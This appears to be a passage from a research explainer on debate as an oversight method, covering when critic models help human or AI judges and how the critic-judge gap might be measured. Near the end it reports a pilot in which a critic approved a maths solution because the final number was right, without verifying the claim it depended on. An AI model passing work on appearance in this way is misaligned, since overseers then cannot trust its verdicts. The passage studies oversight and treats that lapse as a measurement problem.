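General ability doesn't fully determine which judges benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues used the same debater with every judge, and its advantage was largest over people and open-source models. People corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker models did not. A gap between critic and judge therefore helps only if the judge can also tell which of the critic's claims to believe.

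### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

A generator-verifier gap is not enough for debate to help. The gpt-oss debater was 12 points better at verifying than at solving problems, but its judge did not gain significantly from debate on code. Replacing the larger Qwen debater's judge removed most of the benefit of debate, even though the gap stayed the same.

Elasky and colleagues also call the gap necessary, but every debater in their experiment had one, so the experiment can't show that debate fails without it. There is good reason to think the gap isn't necessary in the debates about hidden stories. The researchers made one debater defend the correct answer, so neither debater had to detect which answer was wrong. Debaters who had read the story could help a judge who hadn't, even if they verified answers no better than they produced them.

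A critic that chooses whether to object does have to detect errors, but subtracting its solving accuracy from its verification accuracy can miss that ability, as in the earlier example of a model that solves 90% of problems. For its verdicts to be useful, the critic has to reject wrong answers more often than correct ones, but it doesn't have to verify more accurately than it solves.

No one has tested whether any of this carries over to open-ended work. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that a critic could break a vague judgement into smaller claims the judge can assess, such as a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal or an inconsistency between two parts of an essay. They chose code and puzzles because those tasks have reliable ground truth. Even a pilot in mathematics had problems. One critic approved a solution whose final number was right without verifying the claim it depended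 on, and a score based on the final number would count that as a success.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic-judge gap before using debate to reward a model, on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong. Such a set is hard to obtain for research proposals, because experts often disagree about them. The existing judging scores are discouraging. Even the best model in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed with researchers less often than other researchers did. A model's overall verdict would therefore add little to an expert's own judgement, though the model might still point out a specific fault that the expert could confirm.
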